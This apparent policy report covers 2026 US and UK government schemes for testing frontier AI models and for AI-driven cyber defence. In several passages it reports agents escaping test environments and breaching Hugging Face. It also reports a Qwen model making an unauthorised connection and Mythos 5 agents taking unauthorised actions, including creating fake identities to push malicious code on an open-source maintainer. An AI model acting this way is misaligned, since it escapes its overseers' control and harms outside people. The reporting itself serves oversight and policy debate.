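The order shifted influence from Commerce towards the NSA. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* recounts a Wall Street Journal report that officials had directed CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the administration implemented the order. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, took up the matter in June. He wrote in a letter, which his office published as *CAISI Letter* (2026), that open findings help later researchers and the research community as a whole.

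### The August meetings and an unpublished framework

The order set a deadline of 1 August for the framework. In late July it was still unclear what counted as a frontier model and whether the scheme would be truly voluntary, according to *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026). On 3 August a White House official said the framework had been ready on time. *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it.

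The next day officials went over the framework with industry in staff-level meetings. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia were among the companies present, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) also lists Microsoft. The participants discussed open-source models, but it is not known what they concluded. Companies that were not invited did not learn what was in the framework. It was also unclear whether a foreign government could become a trusted partner. The European Union declined to comment to Axios and the United Kingdom did not reply, according to *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

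The White House announced no agreements after the meetings. *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that by October the administration was saying it had reached a testing framework with OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies. The administration had not published the text, so the public knows the names of only two parties. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia attended in August, but that does not prove they signed. The public also does not know which models the government has since tested under the framework. The NSA may well have tested several, since a classified process would leave few traces.

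### For and against a voluntary scheme

Speed is a good argument for acting by executive order. The administration finished the framework two months after signing the order, while Congress has spent more than a year failing to agree on a long renewal of the 2015 Act. Officials can also revise a benchmark without new legislation whenever models improve, which matters when capabilities grow as fast as they did in AISI's tests.

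A voluntary scheme may also encourage developers to be more candid. A developer that shows an unfinished model to a licensing authority risks being refused a licence, so it has reason to present the model in the best light. If the worst outcome is a private warning, its engineers can speak more freely about their concerns. This argument is plausible but hard to test, because the conversations are secret. The reluctance in April suggests that companies also need to know why the government wants the information and how it will use it.

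The administration's case is mostly about innovation. In the order's opening section, Trump attributes American leadership in AI to talent and a refusal to burden the industry with regulation. Section 3 therefore rules out any reading that would authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance for new models. A permit system would probably hurt small developers most, because they have fewer lawyers and less money to survive a delay.

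The obvious weakness is that a developer can decline to take part, or can take part, hear that its model is dangerous and release it anyway. The companies that met officials in August have strong reasons to cooperate, including their reputations and their government business. A newcomer that wants attention, or a company that gives its model away, may have fewer. The Miami Herald reported that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed making a successful review a condition of government contracts, with a permanent enforcement office in the Commerce Department. This would put pressure on large vendors but have little effect on a developer with no federal customers.

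The Commerce Department soon cast doubt on how voluntary the arrangement was. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the department suspended access for any foreign national to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic took the models offline, and the administration relaxed the measure weeks later. Commerce acted under a separate, rarely used authority, so it did not breach section 3, which limits only what that section itself authorises. A developer that refuses to cooperate may still face action under other powers. This gives the framework more force than its text suggests, but companies cannot predict when the government might intervene.

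Five Democratic senators complained about this unpredictability in August. According to CyberScoop, they found the administration too heavy-handed in the suspension of Anthropic's models and too passive about an incident in July, when OpenAI models escaped from a test environment during an internal evaluation and broke into the network of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They warned in *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), published by the Office of Senator Gillibrand, that erratic access to American models would push customers towards open Chinese ones. A statute could specify when the government may restrict a model and how a developer can appeal, which would give companies some of the certainty that supporters of the voluntary scheme say they need.

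Secrecy is a separate problem. The government has good reason to classify the benchmark itself, because a developer that knew the test questions could train a model to stay just below the threshold, and an attacker could learn which techniques worry the NSA. But the government could publish the rules of the process, including who takes part, how long a review lasts and what happens after a bad result, without revealing the tests. More than two dozen advocates from left and right asked for roughly this, the parameters of the review process, in a letter described in IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

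If test results aren't published, outsiders have to trust the government and the developer. The Federation of American Scientists argued in October, in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), that the public should not have to accept AI's high-stakes outputs on faith in institutions. AISI's reports on Mythos Preview and GPT-6.2 Astra show that a government can publish a good deal about a model's cyber capabilities, including the flaws in its own test, without giving attackers instructions.

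### The senators' letter of October 2026

On 13 October Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, asked the administration for a national system of standards, testing and audits. They wrote to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, and to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who also leads the president's new AI task force. By then, several frontier models had escaped their test environments and breached real organisations. OpenAI's staff may have missed hundreds of such incidents over several months, possibly "tens of thousands".

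The senators wanted the Commerce Department's testing centre to lead the work on measurable safety and security standards. According to Johnson, by October the centre had become the administration's main body for testing models, under the name Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, evidently a new title for CAISI. The standards would cover threats such as automated attacks on critical infrastructure, as well as the security of the places where developers build, test and use models internally. The June order barely touches the security of those places. The Hugging Face break-in happened during an internal evaluation, and a government that gets a model at most 30 days before outside partners may get it long after such tests have begun.

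Cantwell and Rounds also proposed federal test sites at the Commerce centre, the national laboratories and the Department of Energy. Staff there would examine models for cyber capabilities, help with biological or chemical weapons, threats to infrastructure, and attempts to escape a test environment or break other rules. These tests would cover much more than the order's cyber benchmark. The senators also wanted universities, independent research organisations and qualified private firms to run tests. They asked for more federal experts in AI and security, and for the NSA and the government's research agencies to help develop defensive AI tools.

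The call for independent testers responds to a problem that Chris Painter, president of the testing organisation METR, had described to Congress in September. METR investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI's invitation, and OpenAI controls who may examine its unreleased models. METR may publish some findings, such as those about potentially catastrophic risks, but non-disclosure agreements restrict what its researchers can say about others. Painter also said that companies now rely largely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems, because agents are too fast and too numerous for people to supervise.

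Federal sites would give testers better equipment and more independence from the companies they examine, but would not by themselves give anyone a right to test a model. Section 3 of the June order does not create that right either, so a general duty to submit models would probably need a law from Congress.

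## The US Super Intelligence Force, the NSA and critical infrastructure

The June order divided responsibility for AI and cybersecurity among the Treasury, the NSA, CISA and several White House offices. On 4 October 2026 President Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the whole federal effort on AI, and chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. Trump has been trying to rebrand AI as "super intelligence", which federal agencies shorten to SI. By early December the task force had started a programme to find flaws in transport networks and had invited bank and utility executives to the White House. The NSA, which Clayton oversees, had meanwhile been talking privately with developers about threats to encryption.

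### An intelligence chief in charge

The task force is supposed to keep the United States ahead in AI and protect Americans' interests, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). It will also reach out to AI companies, infrastructure providers, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations. It reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Its other members include Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal government's personnel office.

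A week earlier, Trump had hosted AI executives at the White House and said they had signed a voluntary accord, under which the industry would in effect police itself. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross took a similar position on 29 September, just before that meeting. *US is looking to weave AI into critical infrastructure for cybersecurity* (Starks, 2026) reported that the administration wanted to build AI into critical infrastructure to defend it, and that Cairncross urged chief executives to monitor what AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) were doing there.

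This approach favours collaboration over heavy regulation, with the government promoting the technology and the executives overseeing its use. A reasonable argument for it is that a company knows its own network better than a regulator in Washington does and can change its safeguards on the day a new model comes out. But the approach depends on operators being able to supervise AI agents. In the same month, METR's president told Congress that AI companies now leave much of this supervision to other AI systems, and a small water utility would probably not do better.

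The list of members does not include CISA, as *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) noted the day after the announcement. None of the four officials runs an agency whose main job is to protect civilian networks, and Clayton is a lawyer who used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission. In November, experts warned that without CISA the group could have trouble working with infrastructure operators, according to *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026).

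The criticism about partners is more convincing than the one about expertise. Clayton can call on the NSA, which has some of the government's best technical staff. But few hospitals or water companies have ever dealt with the NSA, whereas CISA exists to help them. CISA also does much of the practical work, such as launching the Gold Eagle reporting tool with the Treasury (Jamison, *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, August 2026). Operators therefore depend on an agency with no seat on the body that coordinates policy. This could change if the Senate confirms Michael LoSapio, the security chief of the data company Palantir, whom Trump nominated in November to lead CISA.

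Nextgov's *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office* (2026) reported on 23 November that Clayton would also run Cairncross's office on an interim basis. This gives companies a clear contact. However, the June order requires the director of the NSA to consult the National Cyber Director before deciding whether a model is covered, and for now that second opinion comes from Clayton, who already oversees the NSA.

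The Justice Department set up a group in November to coordinate criminal and civil enforcement involving AI, and the group is also the department's main contact with Clayton's task force, according to *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026). Prosecutors need such a contact if a developer spots a criminal using its model. But a developer may wonder whether prosecutors will also see what it tells the task force about its own failures.

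### Resilient SI

On 2 December the task force and the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) started Resilient SI, a programme that uses AI to find and fix vulnerabilities in transport infrastructure. As well as screening air passengers, TSA is responsible for the security of pipelines and railways. According to *美, AI 해킹에 AI로 맞선다…민관 공동 방어체계 구축* (박, 2026), a report in the South Korean newspaper Electronic Times, the programme covers aviation, railways, roads and pipelines. Public and private operators in telecoms, power, water and finance can also use its services.

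| Participant | Contribution |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | AI models for analysing vulnerabilities |
| CrowdStrike, Cloudflare, Palo Alto Networks, Huntress | Round-the-clock detection of threats and response to them |
| Other specialist firms | Simulated attacks, monitoring, and security for the computers that control physical equipment |
| CISA | Free vulnerability scans |
| Carahsoft, a distributor that sells technology to government | A channel for buying the private firms' services |

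An operator can begin with a free CISA scan for weaknesses in its internet-facing systems. It can buy deeper analysis, repairs or constant monitoring through Carahsoft. More companies can join the programme if they meet the requirements for their field.

Resilient SI therefore helps most operators with the cheapest part of securing their systems. An external scan reveals little about the control systems that keep a pipeline running, because they sit behind the company's firewall. A large airline can pay for a closer look, but a small water company may end up with a list of its weaknesses and no budget to deal with them.

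The programme aims to cut the time for finding and fixing flaws from weeks or months to hours or days. AI can probably find flaws that quickly, and can often write fixes that quickly too. Installing the fixes is harder to speed up, partly because an operator can't restart a signalling system in the middle of the day. Testing and installing patches across connected systems can take weeks or months and may disrupt essential services, according to a letter to Clayton that the Senate Commerce Committee (2026) published on 17 November.

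박 mentions no binding commitment by any participant. The entry requirements presumably set a minimum standard, and a contract through Carahsoft would bind a security firm to its customer. But there is no sign that a developer has promised to stay for any period, that an operator must act on what a model finds, or that anyone has to pass the findings to Gold Eagle. TSA can give orders, as it did after a ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline in 2021, when it required pipeline companies to report incidents and strengthen their defences. Resilient SI seems to offer help alongside such orders without adding new duties.

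The senators who wrote to Clayton wanted something broader. They asked the task force to convene leading developers, including open-source ones, together with security companies, infrastructure operators, CISA, the national laboratories and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They gave four reasons for urgency:

- In October, AI uncovered decades-old flaws in PHP, software that millions of websites use, and governments and companies took sites offline to patch them.
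- Large American banks had found unauthorised AI agents in customer accounts, and sometimes could not tell whether the customer had sent the agent.
- A series of cyberattacks in Japan had led to large leaks of data from companies and financial institutions.
- In a security test by the AI company Cohere, a Chinese Qwen model tried to connect to a server in China without authorisation, although the senators accepted that this did not establish malicious intent.

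Some of this was already under way when Resilient SI began two weeks later. On 25 November the administration announced a government-wide plan to protect critical infrastructure, in which it promised to test advanced models with major technology companies. The senators' most useful addition was their proposal that NIST develop evaluation methods and standards for defensive AI tools. A railway that buys a scan from one of the listed firms can check the flaws the scan reports, but can't easily tell which ones it missed.

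### The NSA and encryption research

Much of the encryption on the internet depends on mathematical operations that are easy to perform but extremely hard to reverse. For example, a computer can multiply two large prime numbers instantly, but no known method can recover them from the product in a practical amount of time. Anyone who finds a fast way to reverse such an operation could read protected messages or impersonate a bank. Post-quantum cryptography uses different mathematics because future quantum computers could break the older methods.

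*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that developers and the administration had been discussing possible shortcuts since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the NSA and the Commerce Department's testing centre that they were making much faster progress than expected on the relevant mathematics. They hadn't broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this work, but it is unclear whether all of them did. Some intelligence officials feared that China could steal the results and use them to break encryption.

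On 2 December the government published two notices that were hard to reconcile. In one, issued alone, the NSA warned that the discoveries seriously endangered the encryption that protects sensitive data. In the other, the NSA and two other federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat, The Rupture Brief (2026) reported. The conflicting notices unsettled markets. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the administration and the companies coordinated statements on 5 December to calm the public.

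Anthropic (2026) published the companies' joint statement. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They promptly reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. The weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Both companies now plan to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027, years earlier than they had planned. The companies did not name the affected algorithms, and The Rupture Brief adds that they will not publish their methods.

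This was coordinated disclosure under unusual conditions. When Mythos Preview found the flaw in wolfSSL, the maker could write a patch and users could install it. A mathematical weakness can't be patched, so everyone who relies on an affected method has to replace it. That can take a large organisation years, so the customary 90 days before disclosure would be far too short. The companies therefore had good reason to withhold the details. But secrecy only helps until someone else finds the same weaknesses, and according to the joint statement, American labs are not the only ones doing research. Without the details, a bank also has to guess which of its systems to replace first.

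The NSA may want more than consultation. Reuters reported on 6 December that the agency was considering several rules, which are summarised in *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (Satter, 2026). Staff would need government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work that uses AI. Developers would have to limit how far commercial users could search for weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms. The NSA would be the first to see any significant findings in AI-backed code-breaking.

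On 8 December the agency responded that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports". It said that foreign intelligence services were targeting the companies' models, research and people, and that it was working with the companies to defend them so that they could develop their technology "at full speed". Lotz (2026), in *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*, quotes the statement at length.

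The denial and the reports may both be accurate. An agency can ask a few companies to set aside one line of mathematics without slowing AI in general, and the quoted statement does not mention a pause or the possible rules. Protection from spies is also compatible with a pause, since spies can't steal a code-breaking method that a developer never finished. The companies themselves describe the consultation over disclosure, so it is well established. The evidence for the pause is weaker because it comes from news reports that do not name their sources.

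VandeHei also claims that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows their release. He writes that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, which he does not identify, and likens this to a secret regulatory regime. If he is right, the testing scheme under the June order is voluntary mainly in name. A company that wants to keep the government's goodwill may treat an NSA request much like an order, even though it has no published criteria to consult and no way to appeal.

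The proposed first look at findings would raise a different problem, because the NSA both protects American systems and breaks other countries' codes. When a developer reports a weakness in a widely used algorithm, one part of the agency has a reason to warn everybody and another has a reason to keep it secret and use it. In this case the NSA issued a warning sooner than the companies had expected, but requiring developers to go to the agency first would still make the public more dependent on its choices.

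Developers have not publicly objected to a larger role for government here. Euronews' *OpenAI e Anthropic sostengono un maggiore ruolo dei governi sui rischi AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, thinks the US government should decide how AI companies handle flaws in cryptography. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, supports a global pause in AI development, but only if China takes part. Altman's position is sensible because a private company has no mandate to decide when the world's banks learn that their encryption may fail. It is also convenient for developers, who can share the blame if they follow official instructions and the timing turns out badly. Any pause that the NSA could arrange by itself would reach only American companies, and Amodei's condition addresses that weakness.

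### The December round table

The task force planned its own meeting with infrastructure executives at the White House for the afternoon of 9 December. According to Stan (2026), in *Dimon and IBM's Krishna join Vance for White House AI security talks*, Vice President JD Vance intended to attend, and Clayton and Kupor were to lead the discussion. Officials had been preparing the meeting for weeks. They wanted to build on existing coordination with infrastructure companies and discuss how to better protect the companies' systems.

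The guest list included the heads of two of the largest American banks, Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase and David Solomon of Goldman Sachs. Arvind Krishna of IBM represented the technology industry. Most of the other guests run companies that move goods or supply basic services: FedEx, the warehouse owner Prologis, the power company Southern Company, California Water Service Group and Eastman Chemical. The list also included two trade groups, the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure and the Independent Community Bankers of America. The bankers' group could speak for small banks that have no AI specialists.

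None of the named guests came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so the round table is a cooperation table only in a loose sense. Without the developers present, executives can speak more frankly about the companies whose products they are being urged to buy. But a power company can't learn from a bank what the next model will be able to do or when it will come out, so someone in the government has to put those questions to the developers and bring back answers.

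Dimon had recently shown that frankness when, according to the Financial Times, as cited by Stan, he compared paying frontier developers for cyber defence to "buying a fire extinguisher from the arsonists". His bank was among the first partners in Project Glasswing, so he has experience of the product. The comparison is only partly fair, because the flaws that models find are usually old ones in other companies' software, and attackers could have found them without AI, though more slowly. However, developers do profit from a danger that their own research has made more urgent. Resilient SI is awkward for the same reason, since it offers operators paid services built on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models.

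### Anthropic as partner and supply-chain risk

Anthropic supplies models for Resilient SI, and S&P Global (2026) reported in July that Gold Eagle would draw on frontier capabilities such as those of Anthropic's Mythos model. Yet the Pentagon has designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep a supplier's products out of sensitive military systems. The Pentagon's chief technology officer sits on the task force that started Resilient SI, and the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, consulted Anthropic about encryption.

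The dispute began over how the military could use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The company had set red lines on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to Digital Watch's technology news round-up, *Deepfake scams target Indian global executives*. It asked for assurances on both, but the government refused to accept any restrictions. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. In October, The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* reported that the company had asked all the court's judges to reconsider.

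*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that an appeals court majority upheld Anthropic's designation and accepted the government's argument that the company's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

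The two roles can coexist in practice because they concern different customers. The designation concerns military systems, while Resilient SI serves civilian operators, who decide whose services to buy. The government also has little choice but to talk to Anthropic, because officials need to know if the company finds a weakness in encryption, whatever they think of its terms for selling to the military.

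The reasoning behind the designation could also apply outside the military. If a developer's influence over its model makes the model unsafe for the armed forces, a pipeline operator might ask why it should let the same model examine its systems. A model that scans software and reports flaws has less power than one that helps run a weapon, and engineers can check its reports before they act. These differences only partly answer the concern, because the scan also produces a list of the operator's weaknesses, which the operator would want to keep from an untrustworthy supplier. The administration can't easily hold that Anthropic is too risky for the Pentagon but safe enough for the power grid unless it explains the difference.

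Other agencies have also changed course on Anthropic. The Commerce Department's June restrictions on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 lasted less than three weeks. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the administration's approach volatile and argued that it undercut global safety and governance. Taking part in one government programme does not protect a developer from another agency. Anthropic has kept cooperating anyway, perhaps because it wants influence over how officials handle the risks it reports. A smaller company with fewer lawyers might decide it is safer to stay away.

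## The United Kingdom: an AI Security Institute and a call to developers

The British government has much less power over American AI developers than the US government, which can put pressure on them in ways that no other government can. Google DeepMind has its head office in London but belongs to an American company, while OpenAI and Anthropic only have branches there. The AI Security Institute (AISI) still tests their newest models, often before release, because the companies let it. In April 2026 the British government also asked developers to help build AI systems that would defend the country's critical networks. That request led to a funded programme, but apparently not to a standing forum.

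### How Britain came to test American models

The British government set up the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November 2023, the same month it hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. By then it had built one of the largest safety evaluation teams in the world, according to its paper *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. It had also reported results for four language models from major companies, run several pre-release tests, signed a memorandum of understanding with its American counterpart, and begun joint testing with it.

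Developers also benefit from the arrangement. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes the purpose of the work as helping governments understand the risks of AI and helping developers make their systems more secure. AISI employs specialists in adversarial machine learning, the study of how to deliberately make AI systems fail or misbehave. They look for ways around a model's safeguards and work closely with the developer to close them. Private contractors offer similar tests, but unlike AISI, few can ask an intelligence service what real attackers are doing.

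The companies are also expanding in Britain. In April 2026 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said that OpenAI had chosen the country for its first permanent base outside the United States and that Anthropic was expanding there to 800 employees. Their expansion gives them some reason to stay on good terms with the government, although there is no direct evidence that this affected access.

### What the access agreements cover

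AI minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament on 8 July that AISI receives pre-release access to recent core frontier models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). His list does not include Meta, xAI or any Chinese developer. AISI can download open models without permission, but only after release, when attackers can download them too.

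For some of this work, developers give AISI more access than a paying customer would get. Whittaker mentions "deep system access", which AISI highlighted in September 2025, in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*. The following month, Anthropic and OpenAI described how AISI and its American counterpart had tested their safeguards. To measure a model's most dangerous capabilities, AISI runs it without the developer's cyber classifiers, the filters that block requests for help with hacking. This shows what an attacker could do after getting around the filters. Testers keep the filters on when they want to learn how hard they are to get around.

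AISI also tests models after release. In July 2026 it ran cyber tests on Anthropic's Mythos 5, which customers already had access to in June. Later tests are useful because developers change their safeguards and attackers find new methods, but the results come too late to warn defenders before a launch.

What AISI has already published is the best guide to what the agreements allow it to publish. Its reports on simulated attacks show that it can release success rates, costs and comparisons between companies' models. But outsiders can't know what AISI leaves out, and developers have an interest in keeping some details private, such as a weakness in their safeguards that they have not yet fixed.

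A developer that refuses to take part breaks no law and can still sell its model in Britain. Narayan defended the voluntary system in July, though he did not rule out legislation.

### From test runs to publication in July 2026

AISI can work quickly once it has a model. Between 25 and 28 July it carried out 122 cyber test runs with Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol working as agents. It gave the models internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. AISI recorded 19 actions that the testers had not authorised, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol, across 10 of the runs. The results were public by 6 August, at most nine days after the last run.

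In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the maintainers, created false online identities and tried to persuade a maintainer to approve the code. The attempt failed, and AISI found no real-world harm from any of the incidents.

These results are weak evidence of how often a customer's agent would behave this way, because ordinary customers have the classifiers on. They do show that a government test can put outsiders at risk, including the maintainer, who had not agreed to take part in an experiment. AISI deserves some credit for reporting incidents that also reflected badly on its own controls. Handing the work to private testers would not remove the danger. On 6 August Meta disclosed that a mistake at the security firm Irregular had let a Meta model reach the internet during a test and exploit a vulnerability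 in an outside service.

### The institute and the National Cyber Security Centre

AISI measures what models can do, while the NCSC, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, runs the country's cyber defence.

| | AI Security Institute | National Cyber Security Centre |
|---|---|---|
| Main task | Test models and their safeguards | Help organisations protect their networks |
| Works mostly with | AI developers | Government, businesses and infrastructure operators |
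| Produces | Evaluations for ministers, developers and the public | Guidance, warnings and help with serious incidents |
| Role after the Mythos announcement | Measured the model's skill at attack | Advised organisations on how to prepare |

The two roles fitted together well in the UK government's April *AI cyber threats open letter to business leaders*, in which ministers cited AISI for an independent assessment of what models can do and directed companies to the NCSC for help. The letter advised companies to take the same steps against AI-driven attacks as against any others, according to *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026) by techUK, the technology industry's trade association. This advice was reasonable, because the networks AISI used for its tests were weakly defended.

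The division may also make developers more comfortable, because a company can show AISI an unreleased model without handing it directly to an intelligence agency. The American scheme, by contrast, gives the NSA a central role. But the separation is not strict. AISI and the NCSC have written together about how defenders can use AI to harden systems and detect threats, according to AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*. Since the autumn they have also been working out how the country should respond to a major incident involving AI agents, which could spread faster than the emergencies that governments usually plan for.

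The NCSC and the science ministry also run the Government Cyber Coordination Centre, which tries out frontier models on the government's own defences, as the UK government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes. By October, two pilots had helped find and fix more than a thousand potential vulnerabilities in government systems, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). The total would be more informative with a breakdown by severity.

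### The call of 22 April 2026

Jarvis made the government's request at CYBERUK, a government cyber security conference in Glasgow. He asked frontier AI companies to "co-develop AI for national cyber defence" with the government (*Security Minister’s speech to CYBERUK 2026*). The aim was a system that could find and deal with vulnerabilities in the most critical networks by itself, faster than any human team.

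He mainly argued that the government could not protect critical infrastructure just by buying commercial products. The government had classified intelligence about threats, and the companies had engineers and could move fast, so each side needed the other. His point about products is fair. A standard scanner is unlikely to be built with much information about a particular power station's control system, and the station's operator may be unable to give the scanner's maker the details without the government's involvement.

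Jarvis was much vaguer about what developers would have to do. He did not say how many engineers they should provide, who would own the results or whether the government would pay. He said only that a formal agenda would follow "in due course".

That day he also announced £90 million in government funding over three years to strengthen cyber resilience, including at small and medium-sized businesses, through existing schemes run by the science ministry and the NCSC. The government did not set any of it aside for work with developers. The total is about $120 million, not much more than the $100 million in usage credits that Anthropic alone had committed to Project Glasswing.

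### What the Cyber Resilience Pledge requires

Jarvis had a more precise request for companies that do not build AI. He invited them to sign a voluntary Cyber Resilience Pledge, whose signatories make three commitments. The UK government's *Cyber Resilience Pledge declaration* (2026) adds deadlines:

- Make cyber security a responsibility of the board. The company follows the government's code of practice on cyber governance, and all board members take NCSC training within three months and then every year.
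- Join Early Warning, a free NCSC service that alerts organisations to vulnerabilities and signs of attack, within one month.
- Require suppliers to hold Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate for protection against common attacks. The company registers for a tool that checks suppliers' certificates within two months.

None of this is specific to AI. The commitments cost a large company little. The one about suppliers could have the widest effect, because a big retailer can push many small firms to improve. If a signatory falls short, the government can do little beyond removing it from the public list of signatories.

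By the launch in July, more than 60 businesses had signed, including Marks & Spencer, Vodafone, Cloudflare and Microsoft UK, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Launches Cyber Resilience Pledge, Claiming 60+ Signatories*. Fewer than 15 belonged to the FTSE 350, an index of the largest companies on the London stock market, although ministers had written to every company in it. This is a poor result for a pledge that ministers had called practical and achievable. Microsoft develops AI models, but the pledge covers its own security and its suppliers', not building a national defence system.

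### Cyber Shield and the National Cyber Action Plan

The first details of the promised agenda came on 27 May, when GCHQ's director, Anne Keast-Butler, said the agency had drawn up a blueprint for using AI agents in national cyber defence, according to SecurityWeek. On 7 July the NCSC and the science ministry announced the project as Cyber Shield and invited frontier developers, universities, infrastructure operators and security companies to take part.

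Cyber Shield would use "red" agents, which search a network for weaknesses as an attacker would, and "blue" agents, which detect and contain intruders. Each network's owner would stay in control of the agents. The agents would start by identifying vulnerabilities and later move on to automatic repairs. The NCSC plans to test the technology with defenders in government and critical sectors before turning it into products that can be sold widely, according to IT Pro's *The NCSC wants to build an AI-powered 'Cyber Shield'*.

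Automatic repair is the hard part because network owners would have to let an agent make significant changes to live systems in real time. The NCSC therefore wants AI that is reliable and can explain its decisions. A blue agent that mistakes a hospital's patient database for an infected machine and disconnects it could do as much harm as an attacker.

The invitation was informal. Interested organisations were to email the NCSC while officials worked out how partners would come together, according to Conventus Law's *UK National Cyber Security Centre calls for input*. At that stage, developers could offer help but had no meeting to attend and no agreed way to exchange vulnerability reports with the other partners.

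The October budget provided £194 million for cyber defence. That sum includes £60 million for Cyber Shield, according to the Cabinet Office's *Security Minister issues Call to Action* (2026). The budget also funded a £70 million vulnerability centre at the NCSC.

On 9 December the government published its long-delayed National Cyber Action Plan, prepared with intelligence agencies, police and more than 500 businesses. The plan contains more than 40 measures, including a ban on ransomware payments by public bodies and some infrastructure operators. Martin writes in *UK launches long-delayed National Cyber Action Plan* that it creates no new legal obligations apart from the rules on ransomware. The government says it will intervene further if voluntary measures fail, but has not explained how it will judge whether they have failed.

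Developers have little place in the measures that the Cabinet Office highlighted at the launch. It named no AI company as a partner in Cyber Shield, one of those measures, and gave developers no new duties. Jarvis's emphasis had also changed since April, when he urged developers to share responsibility for defending the country. In December he said that AI was exposing old vulnerabilities, which "greater guardrails on AI alone" would not fix, and he called on government and industry to raise their security standards. That priority makes sense because the AI-driven attacks that the NCSC saw in the autumn exploited familiar weaknesses, but it does little to address his own point that critical infrastructure needs more than ordinary products.

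It is therefore unclear which developers, if any, accepted the April invitation. Some may be talking to GCHQ in private. OpenAI expanded its Trusted Access for Cyber programme on 14 April, but that was a week before Jarvis spoke. The government has not announced a standing forum for developers, agencies and infrastructure operators. The Prime Minister's AI Taskforce leads wider work on AI, but it is unclear whether developers have seats on it. Britain still relies mostly on AISI's relationships with individual companies.

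### How secure is access by consent?

These relationships came under strain twice in 2026. In June, the US Commerce Department barred foreigners from Anthropic's most advanced models. Downing Street lobbied the White House for an exemption, according to *Cut off from the world's most powerful AI* (Ingham, 2026). Washington soon relaxed the restrictions, and by late July AISI was testing one of the models, Mythos 5.

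In the September dispute, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until the US government had reviewed them. Its explanation was "because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). According to Politico reporting cited in Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), the companies did not object, and Anthropic limited AISI's access to its new model, Mythos 5.1. This was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). It is unclear whether the earlier refusal had anything to do with the US government.

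The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Narayan said that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, following work with developers and the US government. AISI's December results for GPT-6.2 Astra confirm that it was again testing leading American models.

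Supporters of the voluntary approach can argue that developers give AISI access because it does its job well. They have shared models with it for years without any legal duty, and they get useful criticism in return. A weaker institute would probably get less access, because a company gains little from showing an unreleased model to people who can't find its flaws.

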